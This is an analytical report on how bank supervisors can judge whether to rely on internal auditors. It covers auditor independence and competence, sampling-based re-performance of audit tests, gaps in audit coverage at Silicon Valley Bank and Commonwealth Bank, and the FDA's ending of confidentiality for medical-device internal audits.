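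The auditors' mistakes also affected other documents. The OCC alleged that staff used audit findings when they wrote the annual memoranda on executive pay, which rated the Community Bank's handling of sales practices as satisfactory. The bank later gave those memoranda to the OCC.

### Auditors who expect to become managers

Many companies use internal audit as a training ground for managers. People join or transfer into it for a relatively short time, on the understanding that they will move on to management jobs elsewhere in the company (Chacko 2020, *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*). Career auditors seek promotion within internal audit. A trainee may well be auditing a future boss, and *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* identifies the risk that trainees will not report problems, to win favor with senior managers.

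In *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised ...?*, Rose, Rose and Norman report an experiment with 74 internal auditors. They measured how willing the auditors were to resist managers who wanted to be aggressive about when to count sales as revenue. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were less objective than those who did not. The researchers also varied how much control the board had over these promotions. Board control is a usual safeguard, but auditors were less objective when the board had more control.

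The experiment concerned promotions out of internal audit, so it does not discredit board control of the chief audit executive's pay. But it suggests that an attractive job still tempts internal auditors when the board offers it.

Other studies have found similar results. *Internal audit characteristics and managerial discretion in financial reporting* repeated Barr-Pulliam's experiment but varied whether internal audit was a training ground. Participants thought earnings manipulation was less likely when internal audit was not a training ground, although the effect depended on how often the auditors tested. Messier and colleagues found in 2011 that external auditors can regard training-ground auditors as less objective and rely on their work less. External auditors face a decision similar to a supervisor's, since both must judge whether someone else's testing can replace their own.

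The experiments used hypothetical cases, so nobody's career was at stake. In real cases, auditors might give in more easily, or they might take their duties more seriously because real money is involved. The results support a concern about using internal audit as a training ground, but a supervisor cannot use them to work out how many findings a particular bank's auditors have softened.

### Does closeness buy knowledge?

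Defenders of close ties argue that auditors who know the business find more, and that managers listen to them. In *The value to management of using the internal audit function as a management training ground*, Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018) surveyed 355 chief audit executives. The executives thought senior managers were more likely to act on recommendations from auditors being trained for management, and an experiment confirmed the survey results. Managers favored these recommendations mainly because they believed these auditors had more natural ability.

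Internal audit experience may also bring benefits after auditors leave the role. Ege, Seidel and colleagues (2022) found that managers' past work in internal audit helped to restrain "real" earnings management, in which a company changes its operations to reach a profit target, for example by postponing research. Ismael and Kamel found that in UK companies the competence of internal auditors did more than their independence to reduce the inflation of earnings.

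Ismael and Kamel's result is the most serious challenge to the emphasis on independence, because auditors who do not understand derivatives will miss a mispriced one even if they are free from pressure. But competence does not require close ties to the trading desk, since a bank can hire career auditors who know derivatives. The benefit that Carcello and colleagues found applies to recommendations the auditors made, but a supervisor also has to worry about the ones they left out. The restraint that Ege and colleagues found comes after auditors have become managers, so it gives no assurance about their earlier audits.

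Much of what Wells Fargo's auditors knew about the misconduct came from the bank's corporate investigators, who warned of a worsening trend, and some came from articles in the Los Angeles Times in 2013. An outsider would have lacked the investigators' figures, so the auditors did benefit from being inside the bank. But that benefit came from their access to the bank's information, not from their friendly relations with the Community Bank's executives. McLinko's partnership with the executives mostly gave the executives advance notice of what the auditors and the examiners were thinking.

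A supervisor can therefore value the auditors' inside knowledge without accepting close ties to the managers they audit. Examiners could ask where a bank's auditors usually work next, and look more closely at audits of departments that often hire them. This check matters more when the auditors' approval is enough to close a supervisor's finding, because managers then have more reason to press the auditors to approve.

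## How does a supervisor judge the quality of audit work?

Auditors who have no reason to please managers can still do poor work. So the examiners at the $40 billion bank had to judge how well the payments auditors had tested large transfers before they dropped their own test.

### What an examiner inspects

Examiners can start by looking at who did the audit. An auditor who doesn't understand payment software may confirm that every transfer shows two approvals without noticing that one person can enter both. The Federal Reserve expects a bank's auditors to together have the skills to audit every part of the bank. Audit managers should look for gaps in those skills at least once a year and fill them by hiring, training, rotating staff through the business or using outside specialists. Examiners can compare the latest list of gaps with the businesses the bank now runs. Training hours are a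 poorer guide, since an auditor can spend the usual minimum of 40 hours a year on subjects unrelated to payments. Supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) have found that several large banks have too few auditors or lack specific expertise, for example in cybersecurity. On average, auditors make up 1% of staff at the banks the ECB classes as significant.

Auditors usually assess the risk a business would pose without controls, then allow for the controls to determine the risk that remains. The Fed expects them to give a specific reason for each overall risk score. A low score is suspect if it depends on controls that only managers have checked. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025, auditors should rely on managers' information about risks only if the auditors have concluded that the firm's risk management is effective.

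An examiner can judge the scope of an audit by comparing the risks in the planning notes with the steps in the audit programme. If the notes mention that staff could split a large transfer into two small ones to avoid a second approval, the programme should include a step to look for split transfers.

A sample can miss a problem if it is drawn from the wrong list. If auditors pick 60 transfers from a list of those the system marked as approved, even perfect testing won't find a transfer that skipped approval, because none is on the list. So the examiner needs to know where the list came from and what period it covered, as well as how many items the auditors picked. The IIA also asks auditors to consider testing every item, which software often makes practical.

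The IIA considers workpapers good if another informed and competent person could repeat the work and get the same results. The Fed also expects an experienced reviewer to go over all audit work as it proceeds. If a manager signed off on forty workpapers on the afternoon the report went out, the examiner may doubt that the manager read them.

The examiner next checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose three of the 60 transfers lacked a second approval, yet the auditors called the control effective. Under the IIA's standards, auditors must report a significant risk as a finding but have discretion over lesser ones, so they should explain in the workpapers why the three failures were not significant. Perhaps the second approver had agreed on a recorded telephone line. If the explanation first appeared after the head of payments had commented on the draft, the examiner should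 ask who wrote it. Comparing drafts could also have exposed the changes that the Community Bank's risk officer made to an audit report at Wells Fargo.

Examiners also check whether managers fix the problems that auditors report. The Fed wants the audit committee to know how long issues have been open and which are overdue, and examiners can use the same figures to see whether auditors let managers repeatedly postpone fixes. After a fraud or a large loss, the Fed expects auditors to evaluate management's explanation of what went wrong and, in some cases, to conduct their own review, including of how their audits could improve. If money disappeared through a transfer that needed only one approval, four months after a clean audit, examiners would want to know whether the fault was new or the auditors had missed it.

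### Reviews of the auditors

The Fed also expects an audit function to assess its own quality every year. The assessor should be independent of the audits under review, and the results should go to the audit committee. The IIA's *Quality Assurance and Improvement Program (QAIP)* defines quality as both conforming with the profession's standards and achieving the audit function's own performance objectives. The chief audit executive sets those objectives after considering what the board and senior managers expect. If they mostly want audits finished on time, a function could meet its objectives with punctual but shallow audits.

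A qualified, independent team from outside the firm must assess the internal audit function at least once every five years, and at least one member must hold the IIA's Certified Internal Auditor qualification. Alternatively, the auditors can assess themselves and have an independent outsider validate the result. In either case, the board should require the assessor to send it the complete results directly, so that the chief audit executive cannot soften them first.

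The IIA does not count assessors from another department of the firm or from its parent company as independent. Two firms may not assess each other, because each would have a reason to be lenient, but three or more may assess one another in rotation.

The five-year interval between external assessments is a convention, and it was three years until the IIA lengthened it in 2002, according to the IIA's *Quality Assessment Manual for the Internal Audit Activity*. The first five years start when an audit function formally adopts the standards, as the IIA's *When should our internal audit activity have an external QA?* explains, so a new function may work for years before an outsider assesses it. A supervisor also can't assume that every function follows the rules. In a 2010 survey cited in Bank Director's *Scandals and Internal Audit*, only 38% of chief audit executives in finance said they fully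 complied with the IIA's quality assurance standard of the time.

A favourable external assessment is useful evidence, and an examiner can check whether the auditors have fixed the weaknesses it lists. But the assessor judges whether the audit function as a whole meets professional standards, while the examiner has to decide whether this year's payments audit can replace a particular test. The people who did that audit may have joined after the assessment. The bank also chooses the assessor, under a plan that the chief audit executive draws up and the board approves.

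Assessors may be inconsistent. The IIA Netherlands has tried to address this. Its *Scaling Guidelines, based on GIAS, Manual for the Quality Assessment* sets out when assessors should grade an internal audit function as complying only partially or not at all, and a supervisory body oversees the assessments. This should make the grades easier to compare, but an examiner would still need to look at the audits.

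External auditing shows why supervisors should be careful about trusting quality programmes. Accounting firms have detailed standards and their own quality controls, and in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) also inspects them. According to the PCAOB's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules*, in about 40% of the company audits that inspectors reviewed in 2022, the auditor had signed an opinion without gathering enough evidence to support it. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. The gaps were found because outside inspectors reviewed the audit files.

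### The rules for external auditors

External auditors have more detailed rules than bank examiners for using internal auditors' work. The international rules are in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for audits of financial statements.

An external auditor must evaluate three things before using the work:

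1. whether the internal auditors' position in the firm, and the policies that apply to them, support their objectivity
2. whether they are competent
3. whether they work in a systematic and disciplined way, including quality control

If the internal auditors fail on any of these, the external auditor must not use their work. Competence and a strong position in the firm, such as a direct line to the board, cannot make up for each other. The Fed's single grade is similarly strict. Above the minimum, though, the IAASB treats objectivity and competence as matters of degree, so the external auditor can make more use of a stronger internal audit function.

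A team with another title can qualify as internal audit, and so can an outside contractor. Staff who run the operations they check usually do not qualify, and the external auditor has to treat their checks as another control to test.

The external auditor must do more of the work directly as the risk of error in the accounts rises, or as the work requires more judgement. In an IAASB example, an internal auditor working under the external auditor's direction may check how long customers' bills have gone unpaid, but the external auditor must decide whether the company has set aside enough money for bills that customers will never pay. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, chose to prohibit internal auditors from working under the external auditor's direction. For the most significant risks, external auditors may use internal audit's work only where it involves limited judgement. The Fed's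 instruction to consider extra work in high-risk areas is much looser.

External auditors must also read the relevant internal audit reports, check that the evidence supports the conclusions, and re-perform some of the work. They do not have to repeat tests in every area. They can retest the items the internal auditors tested or, where that is impossible, test similar ones. The IAASB considers re-performing work more persuasive than interviewing the internal auditors, watching them work or reading their workpapers.

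External auditors alone are responsible for their opinion, so they cannot excuse a mistake by blaming the internal auditors who made it. They must also judge whether, overall, they have done enough of the audit themselves.

The US standard, AS 2605, takes most of its wording from an older text, the PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*. It has the same rule on responsibility and also requires the external auditor to test some of the internal auditors' work. It has no separate test for a systematic approach, but the external auditor considers audit programmes and workpapers when judging competence. One factor in judging objectivity is whether the company stops internal auditors from auditing a department they are about to join, a conflict of interest that cooling-off periods for new recruits don't address.

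In a letter to the PCAOB, the IIA (2026) complained that AS 2605 had changed little since 2003 and asked for an update. It wants external auditors to judge internal audit against the IIA's own standards and to be allowed to base that judgment on the five-yearly assessment. Clearer criteria could make decisions more consistent. However, the IIA has an interest in the outcome because it writes those standards and awards the certificate it wants counted as a sign of competence. It accepts that "reliance is not delegation" and does not propose to share the external auditor's responsibility.

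The Fed's 2013 policy sets no minimum amount of re-performance, so an examiner may skip a test after only reading the auditors' work. But reading the workpapers will not reveal a wrong result that an auditor documented well. Unlike external auditors, examiners can return to the subject at any time and have no annual opinion to sign, but this advantage does not seem to justify asking for less proof than an accounting firm would.

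### What 30 repeated tests can prove

Suppose the payments auditors checked 2,000 large transfers and recorded whether each had two approvals. An examiner picks 30 of these checks at random, repeats them, and gets the auditors' result every time. Some of the other 1,970 results could still be wrong.

Call the share of wrong results *p*. A randomly chosen check then agrees with the auditors' result with probability 1 − *p*, and 30 in a row agree with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰. If 5% of the results were wrong, the examiner would still find no discrepancy about 21% of the time, so a clean set of 30 can't rule out a 5% error rate. At 95% confidence, the examiner can rule out only those error rates at which a clean set would turn up less than 5% of the time. The limit is where (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, which gives

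*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

Up to about 190 of the 2,000 results could therefore be wrong. With 60 clean repeats the limit falls to about 4.9%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. Dividing three by the number of repeats approximates the limit.

The limit is an upper bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it. The auditors may have made no mistakes, but 30 repeats are too few to show that. If one of the 30 disagrees with the auditors' result, the limit rises to about 15%. The reason for the disagreement then matters more than the figure, because an auditor who misunderstood the approval rule may have made hundreds of mistakes, while one who misread a single date has made only one.

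The calculation works only if the examiner chooses the files at random. If the auditors choose the 30 files, they may choose their best ones. The IAASB expects external auditors to concentrate re-performance on risky areas and difficult judgements. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it doesn't give an error rate for the whole audit because the sample isn't random. An examiner who wants to find mistakes and also estimate the error rate can repeat some tests chosen at random and others chosen for their risk or difficulty.

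The calculation also assumes that the examiner recognises every error. An examiner who notices only half of them has to double the limit, so 30 clean repeats would be consistent with an error rate of up to 19%. Some errors can't be found by repeating the auditor's steps. For example, if one employee controls two user accounts, the system will show two approvals, and the auditor and the examiner will both record a pass. To detect this, the examiner needs different evidence, such as a record of which computer each approval came from.

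Agreement between the examiner's results and the auditor's is especially weak evidence of good work when nearly everything passes. If 99% of 2,000 transfers really had two approvals, an auditor who marked them all "approved" without opening a file would be right 1,980 times. An examiner who rechecked 30 of them at random would find no errors, and so miss the deception, about 74% of the time. The examiner would do better to ask for the evidence behind each result and to also recheck transfers that other records suggest were irregular.

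### Do better auditors prevent trouble?

If the qualities that supervisors inspect matter, firms with better internal audit should have fewer problems. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) provides the clearest figures, based on 1,398 yearly observations of 617 US firms from 2000 to 2009. Ege used IIA survey data to score each audit function on its experience, certification, training, size, reporting line to the audit committee and use in training future managers. The study counted as misconduct credible allegations, in federal enforcement actions or settled shareholder lawsuits, that executives had deliberately broken the law, for example through fraud or bribery.

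Ege found that firms whose internal audit quality was one standard deviation above average were about 2.3 percentage points less likely to have misconduct. That is nearly a quarter of the overall rate of 9.9%. Ege controlled for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor.

That does not prove that good auditors prevented misconduct. Honest executives may be more willing to pay for good auditors, so their honesty could explain both the better auditing and the lower misconduct. The study also could count only misconduct that was discovered. It would understate the benefit of good auditors if they exposed more misconduct, and overstate it if they helped firms deal with misconduct before the authorities noticed.

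Ege also compared firms that had misconduct with similar firms that did not. The firms with misconduct had weaker internal audit while it was happening, and afterwards they hired more experienced and better certified auditors. They apparently thought better auditors would help, or wanted to look as if they thought so, but the hiring does not show that the new auditors did help.

When Ege separated the components of quality, competence was associated with less misconduct but objectivity was not. Supervisors should be cautious about concluding that objectivity is unimportant, because a survey can record who receives the audit reports, but directors may still not be fully informed. This happened at Wells Fargo, even though David Julian reported to the audit committee. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, a 2016 study by Abbott, Daugherty, Parker and Peters, found that internal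 audit improved financial reporting only when competence and independence were both present. This supports the IAASB's refusal to let one make up for the other.

The evidence is mixed. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* combined survey answers with company records in Malaysia and initially found that better internal audit was associated with more abnormal accruals. These are accounting adjustments that a firm's ordinary business does not explain, and they may indicate manipulation. One possible reason is that companies with troubled accounts invest in better internal auditors. *The Real Effects of Internal Audit Function Quality* (Abbott, Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, 2022) linked internal audit quality to more efficient investment, particularly at complex firms, but the result did not hold in every subsample.

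Evidence about banks is thinner. *Internal audit and financial reporting in the Spanish banking industry* found better financial reporting where internal auditors were more involved in reviewing it. It relied on a survey that 66% of recipients answered, and it acknowledges that those with stronger audit functions may have been more willing to reply. Akwaa-Sekyi and Moreno Gené examined credit risk at 91 banks in 23 EU countries from 2008 to 2014, but measured the banks' internal controls, not the quality of the auditors who check them.

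All of these studies compare firms, but an examiner has to judge individual audits. An internal audit function that scores well can still do a bad audit of payments. None of the studies measured what happened when a supervisor dropped its own tests because the auditors seemed good.

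## Which areas does internal audit leave uncovered?

The auditors at the $40 billion bank tested payments carefully, but they had not audited the trading desk since it had four people trading government bonds. Careful work in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so before examiners rely on internal audit, they need to know which parts of a bank its auditors have not covered, and why.

### How auditors decide what to cover

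Auditors plan their coverage from a list called the audit universe. A business missing from the list gets no risk score and no place in the audit plan, and the audit committee approves the plan without knowing of the omission. The Federal Reserve wants auditors to review the list at least once a year. One way to find omissions is to check the list against the bank's approvals of new products.

Each bank decides how finely to divide the list. If the entries are broad, a single score can cover very different activities. Suppose an entry called "treasury operations" contains nine routine tasks and one riskier desk that lends out the bank's securities. The entry as a whole scores low, so the auditors review everything in it, including the lending desk, only every four years. This is why the Fed warns about risky activities inside low-scoring entries.

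The Fed also expects the plan to cover risks that cut across departments, which a list based on the organisation chart can easily miss.

### When the plan outgrows the staff

Suppose a bank's audit universe has 240 entries. The auditors score 40 as high-risk and audit them every year, and they audit the other 200 every four years. The plan needs

40 + 200 ÷ 4 = 90 audits a year.

If the auditors have the staff for only 75 audits a year, the bank could keep the high-risk audits on schedule, which leaves 35 a year for the other 200 entries. Covering them all would then take 200 ÷ 35, or about 5.7 years. If the auditors last visited one of these departments in January 2021, they would not return until September 2026.

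The bank has other ways to get down to 75:

| What the bank does | High-risk audits a year | Other audits a year | Cycle for the other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps auditing high-risk entries yearly | 40 | 35 | 5.7 years |
| Audits high-risk entries every 18 months | 27 | 48 | 4.1 years |
| Lowers the scores of 20 high-risk entries | 20 | 55 | 4 years |
| Merges the 200 other entries into 140 | 40 | 35 | 4 years |

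Auditing high-risk entries every 18 months is a real compromise, and it almost meets the Fed's benchmarks of 12 to 18 months for high-risk areas and three or four years for the rest. Lowering scores and merging entries meet the benchmarks exactly, but only on paper, because the 20 rescored businesses are as risky as before and each merged audit has to cover more in the same time. An examiner who checked only whether the bank was keeping to its cycle would miss this, so it is better to compare this year's list and scores with last year's and ask the auditors to justify the changes.

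The bank could also pay for 15 more audits. The Basel Committee considers that a board that approves an audit plan has implicitly agreed to fund it, so directors who approve 90 audits and a budget for 75 contradict themselves. The comparison between plan and budget should be in hours, since an audit of a derivatives model may take as long as several branch audits. The Fed wants the audit committee to see the hours budgeted and the hours used.

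### What Basel puts in scope

Under the Basel Committee's principle 6, internal audit's scope covers every activity and entity of the bank, including subsidiaries, branches and outsourced work. No manager can declare a department off limits. But the principle sets no minimum frequency for audits, so a department can be in scope and still go six years without one.

Principle 7 is more demanding. It requires the plan to adequately cover "matters of regulatory interest", including the main risk management functions, the controls over capital and liquidity, reports to the supervisor, the compliance function and the finance function. On capital, for example, the Committee says auditors should review whether the scenarios in the bank's stress tests are reasonable, as well as whether staff ran the tests. The head of internal audit should also tell the board about any serious disagreement between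 senior managers and the risk staff over how much risk the bank faces, if the risk staff have not done so.

Principle 7 does not define "adequate", and the auditors' own risk assessment still determines how often they review these subjects. A poor risk assessment can therefore undermine this principle as well.

### Where the gaps tend to be

New products are a weak spot. Auditors score a business partly on past audits and past losses, and a new product has neither. Auditors may also not know that the product exists. The Basel Committee asks senior managers to tell internal audit about new products and projects early, so auditors depend partly on the people they audit for this information.

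Outsourced work can also go uncovered, because the charter that gives auditors access to the bank's records doesn't bind a supplier. Unless the contract lets the auditors inspect the supplier's work, they may have to accept the supplier's account of it. Once the bank has closed the department that used to do the work, the work may disappear from the organisation chart and then from the audit universe.

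Banks use models to estimate things such as how long depositors will keep their money at the bank. Few auditors know enough mathematics to challenge these models. An audit can also seem unnecessary because the bank's risk staff usually check the models, although internal audit is supposed to check the risk staff too.

Auditors can easily leave out senior managers' decisions because these don't belong to any department. They may also be reluctant to examine the most powerful people in the bank, or may think that strategy is outside their job. The Basel Committee, however, considers the process for making strategic decisions a proper concern of both auditors and supervisors. Auditors can check whether directors saw the risk figures before approving an acquisition, and they needn't judge whether the acquisition was wise.

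When a bank makes acquisitions or grows rapidly, the list can also omit whole units, because it includes only those the bank had when the auditors last updated it.

### Silicon Valley Bank: risks that nobody audited

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors asked to withdraw about $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day. The FDIC later estimated the cost to its deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

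In May 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and California's bank supervisor issued Silicon Valley Bank an MRIA on internal audit. Such letters are normally confidential, but the Federal Reserve (2023) released this one when it published its review of the bank's failure. The supervisors found that the chief auditor had left independent risk management out of the 2020 and 2021 audit plans, despite signs that it was weak. The auditors gave minimal coverage over two audit cycles to Leerink Partners, a firm the bank had bought in 2019, and did not comprehensively audit the bank's programme to prepare for the stricter rules that apply to large banks. The audit committee did not effectively challenge the chief auditor about these gaps.

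Examiners reviewed internal audit itself that October, and the Federal Reserve judged it "not fully effective", partly because of how it drew up its audit universe. In the letter that followed, the Federal Reserve (2022) reported that the auditors had not identified everything they could audit, and had marked market risk, credit risk and model risk as "not applicable" to SVB Capital, the group's fund management business, without giving a reason. The auditors used a quantitative method to produce their scores, but had little analysis to support them. According to passages of the letter quoted in Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review*, they also had no process for updating their plan when new risks emerged or the organisation changed significantly. This was more serious because the bank had quadrupled in size in about four years.

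The auditors also fell short on Principle 7 subjects. In November 2021 the Federal Reserve criticised their oversight of liquidity. In August 2022 it found their risk assessment not specific enough to identify the risks in capital planning (Federal Reserve, 2022).

It is less clear that better coverage would have saved the bank. Interest-rate risk did much of the damage, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its review of the bank and its parent company (SVBFG), reports that auditors had found wrong data and poor governance in the bank's interest-rate models from December 2020 but lacked the standing to get managers to fix them. The board's risk committee had been told that the bank was breaching its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk. Examiners had also seen the breaches in three successive annual examinations, but had put off a full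 examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023. More audits might only have added to the warnings that people were already failing to act on.

The review also comes from the Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, although the staff who wrote it had not done so directly. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that they wrote with hindsight and had less than seven weeks. Hindsight is unlikely to have shaped the findings on audit coverage, because examiners put them in writing before the bank failed.

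### Commonwealth Bank: findings that nobody acted on

Commonwealth Bank is Australia's largest financial institution. In August 2017 its supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), ordered an inquiry after a series of scandals, including a legal action over breaches of money-laundering law. *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) found that internal audit had discovered many of the bank's most serious compliance problems, but that the bank then failed to deal with them properly.

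The auditors gave a "Red" rating to reports on the most serious weaknesses. They issued Red reports on money-laundering controls in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In the 2015 report, they wrote that work on an issue from 2013 had not progressed because nobody was responsible for the bank's anti-money-laundering processes. In the 2016 report, they wrote that significant issues from both earlier audits were still unaddressed.

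The audit committee did little to make managers fix problems faster. Apart from the chair, its members rarely if ever asked for the full Red reports and relied on the auditors' summaries. The managers responsible for the problems did not routinely have to appear before the committee. They extended their deadlines without its approval, and it received no regular figures on the extensions. The committee described its own approach as a "light hand on the tiller". By October 2017, managers had extended the deadline at least twice for more than a quarter of the open serious issues from unsatisfactory audits of the previous five years. The average time to resolve serious issues had risen from 200 to 275 days in three years.

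Managers marked some issues as closed without fully fixing them. In December 2014 the auditors looked at five money-laundering issues and found that managers had closed four without fully dealing with the risk. Across the bank, the auditors found the same fault in 12% of the issues that business units closed in the first half of 2016, and in 8% of those closed in the second half.

Laker and colleagues also traced a set of control gaps in one business unit. Managers knew about the gaps in December 2011 but did nothing until APRA told them to act a year later. They began a project in May 2013 and ended it in January 2015, although the auditors had reported too little evidence to close some of the issues. They restarted it only after a Red report that October. The bank confirmed that the gaps were closed in March 2018, more than six years after managers first knew of them.

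The inquiry covered only part of the bank's risks, so it does not rule out gaps in the auditors' own coverage. But on money laundering, an examiner who read the audit reports would have had an accurate warning in 2013, while one who looked only at which issues the bank had closed would have been misled.

An examiner who asked for the right records would have seen the two banks differently. At Silicon Valley Bank, the useful record was a list of high-risk areas with the date each was last audited, which would have shown that independent risk management was missing. At Commonwealth Bank, it was a list of serious findings with the age of each and the number of times managers had extended its deadline.

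### What a supervisor can do about a gap

A supervisor that examines the area itself gets its own evidence, usually sooner than it would any other way. This also takes examiners away from other work, so it makes most sense when a large loss could occur before the auditors review the area.

Requiring an audit takes fewer of the supervisor's resources and may improve internal audit. But the work goes to the same people who missed the area, and they may lack the skills for it. It can also be slow. In May 2022 the San Francisco Fed gave Silicon Valley Bank's auditors until the end of August to compare their work with the standards for large banks and write a plan for closing the gaps. Examiners were still finding basic faults in the audit universe in October, and the bank failed five months later. A supervisor that requires an audit may need to test the riskiest areas itself while it waits.

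An outside review can supply expertise that neither the auditors nor the examiners have. The Fed's review concluded that supervisors could have recommended an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank, which might have required the bank to hire an independent reviewer. But hiring outsiders does not guarantee good work. The bank had already paid consultants in 2020 to find gaps in its risk management, and the programme they helped design was ineffective.

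APRA used an outside review to examine how Commonwealth Bank verified borrowers' information when it assessed home loans. The accounting firm PwC, which already knew the bank as its external auditor, reported in May 2017 that it had concerns about seven of the ten controls it examined. Laker and colleagues found no evidence that the audit committee heard about the result, or that the risk committee asked managers to reassess the risk of the mortgage book. The review filled a gap in coverage, but the bank handled the result much as it had handled the Red reports.

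More auditing does not help much when managers ignore what auditors find. On the day it published the inquiry's report, APRA (2018) accepted an enforceable undertaking that committed Commonwealth Bank to a plan for carrying out the recommendations. An outside reviewer, Promontory Australia, reported to APRA every quarter on whether the bank had completed the steps it said it had. Eight years after its auditors' first Red report on money laundering, Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced that it had finished the plan.

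## What should supervisors and internal auditors tell each other?

Audit reports as frank as Commonwealth Bank's are useful as warnings to a supervisor only if the supervisor sees them, but auditors may write less frankly if they expect the supervisor to read their reports.

### What they meet to discuss

Under principle 16 of the Basel Committee's guidance, supervisors should communicate regularly with a bank's internal auditors, mostly in meetings about the auditors' risk analysis, findings, recommendations and plan. The Committee sets no fixed interval, but meetings should be more frequent at larger, riskier and more complex banks, and frequent enough for the supervisor to make sure the bank's fixes work.

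Suppose the examiners at the $40 billion bank ask the chief audit executive why nobody has audited the trading desk for three years. Perhaps the only auditor who understood derivatives resigned and the chief executive blocked a replacement. That would probably not appear in an audit report, and the chief audit executive might not say it with the chief executive in the room.

The Basel Committee lets supervisors decide case by case whether senior managers attend their meetings with internal auditors. Managers can be useful there because they can commit to fixing a problem by a certain date. But if the supervisor excludes them only when something seems wrong, they may guess that the auditor has complained. Setting aside a short part of every meeting for the supervisor and auditor to talk alone would avoid this.

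The Committee suggests they discuss many topics, including fraud, outsourcing, contingency planning, the value of assets that are hard to price, and the handling of clients' money. Supervisors may also request audit reports "from time to time", so the bank doesn't have to send every report.

Supervisors can also share information with auditors. Examiners who have seen the same flaw in payment software at three other banks could warn the auditors without naming the banks. The Committee says only that supervisors "may consider" sharing information that would make audits more effective. Supervisors sometimes have good reason to withhold information, because auditors may pass on what they hear, as Paul McLinko did at Wells Fargo. Managers who learn what examiners plan to test can tidy it up before the examination.

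The Committee expects the supervisor to start the relationship. Under its guidance, auditors should report unresolved findings to the board, but they need not alert the supervisor if the board ignores them. They should also protect confidential information. So examiners should make clear that auditors may speak to them, and should ask auditors directly whether managers have left any serious finding unresolved.

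### When the chief audit executive leaves

The Basel Committee says that when a bank notifies its supervisor of a new chief audit executive, it should include the person's qualifications and experience, and that it should explain the circumstances when one leaves. This rule is under principle 17, on assessing internal audit, which makes sense because a departure can be evidence of how much standing the auditors have.

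The bank writes the notice, so the supervisor hears the bank's version first. A notice might say that the chief audit executive left for personal reasons when she actually resigned because managers had cancelled an audit. The supervisor can get her account by meeting with her. She no longer depends on the bank for her salary, although she may still want a good reference from it.

The Committee asks supervisors only to consider meeting a departing chief audit executive. Supervisors would learn more if they met every one, and nobody could then treat an invitation as a sign of trouble.

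### Does a second reader change the report?

Suppose an auditor finds that the head of payments ignored three warnings about a faulty control. In a report for the audit committee, she might say so. If she expects an examiner to read it and issue an MRA, she may write that management's response "was not always timely". The directors then get the weaker version too. Or she might leave the warnings out of the report and tell the directors about them by telephone.

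If the supervisor sees no reports, however, it can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Examiners need the auditors' records to check a sample, compare drafts or repeat a test. A supervisor that relies on internal audit therefore has to accept some risk to candour.

### The FDA's policy of not looking

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, long gave priority to candour. Some of the firms it regulates have a quality assurance unit, separate from production, that audits their processes. In a policy guide, the FDA (2007) told inspectors not to review or copy these audit reports during routine inspections if the firm had a written quality assurance programme. The FDA had announced this policy for laboratory studies in 1978 and for medical devices in 1996. It wanted to encourage "candid and meaningful" audits.

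The policy still lets the FDA read the audit reports in litigation, under a warrant, or when it has cause to investigate a company that sponsors or monitors a clinical trial. The agency also keeps access to the records that regulations require on product failures and manufacturing errors. Otherwise it can ask the firm to certify in writing that it has done the audits and corrected any problems.

The inspector can learn from a certificate that an audit took place, but not whether it was any good. That may be enough for an inspector who examines the factory anyway, but a bank examiner who wants to drop a test because the auditors have already done it needs to know whether they did it well.

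The FDA ended the exemption for device makers on 2 February 2026. Its inspectors may now read internal audits, audits of suppliers, and senior managers' reviews of the quality system, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*. They may also review records from before that date, apparently including audit reports written while the exemption still applied. Auditors in other industries might reasonably wonder how long a promise of confidentiality will last.

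Device makers had warned that audit reports could become less complete or less useful if the FDA could see them. The FDA replied in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) that it wanted to match regulators abroad, who could already see these reports. It added that firms already keep the records, and that its inspectors could already see complaints, defects and the corrections that followed an audit. It said little about candour beyond calling strong audit programmes fundamental to the "culture of quality" it expects.

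The foreign comparison is the strongest part of this reply, because if device makers that sell abroad still write useful reports, disclosure may do little harm. But the FDA gave no evidence about the quality of those reports. It also left its drug manufacturing rules unchanged, so the older policy appears to still cover drug makers.

Lenz (2026) reports in *Another QMSR Town Hall* that inspectors will request device makers' internal audit records in baseline inspections and in inspections before a product's approval. In other inspections, they will decide whether to request them based on what they find. If they discover a design fault, for example, they may look at how the internal auditors had evaluated design. This is a good test of the auditors, because the inspector already knows about a fault they should have found.

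### Early evidence on candour

By May 2026, the FDA had carried out just over 100 inspections under the new rule. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a conference panel held that month. The moderator asked whether firms would become less open in their internal records. Philip Desjardins, a lawyer, said nobody had raised the problem with him yet and it was too early to know. Jaimi Gaffe, a lawyer at Johnson & Johnson, said the company had trained its staff on the change and was being "more careful" with the language of audits so that they presented the context accurately.

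At one large company, the prospect of disclosure has affected how people write. It is unclear whether the reports got worse, because more careful auditors might remove exaggerations or the findings themselves.

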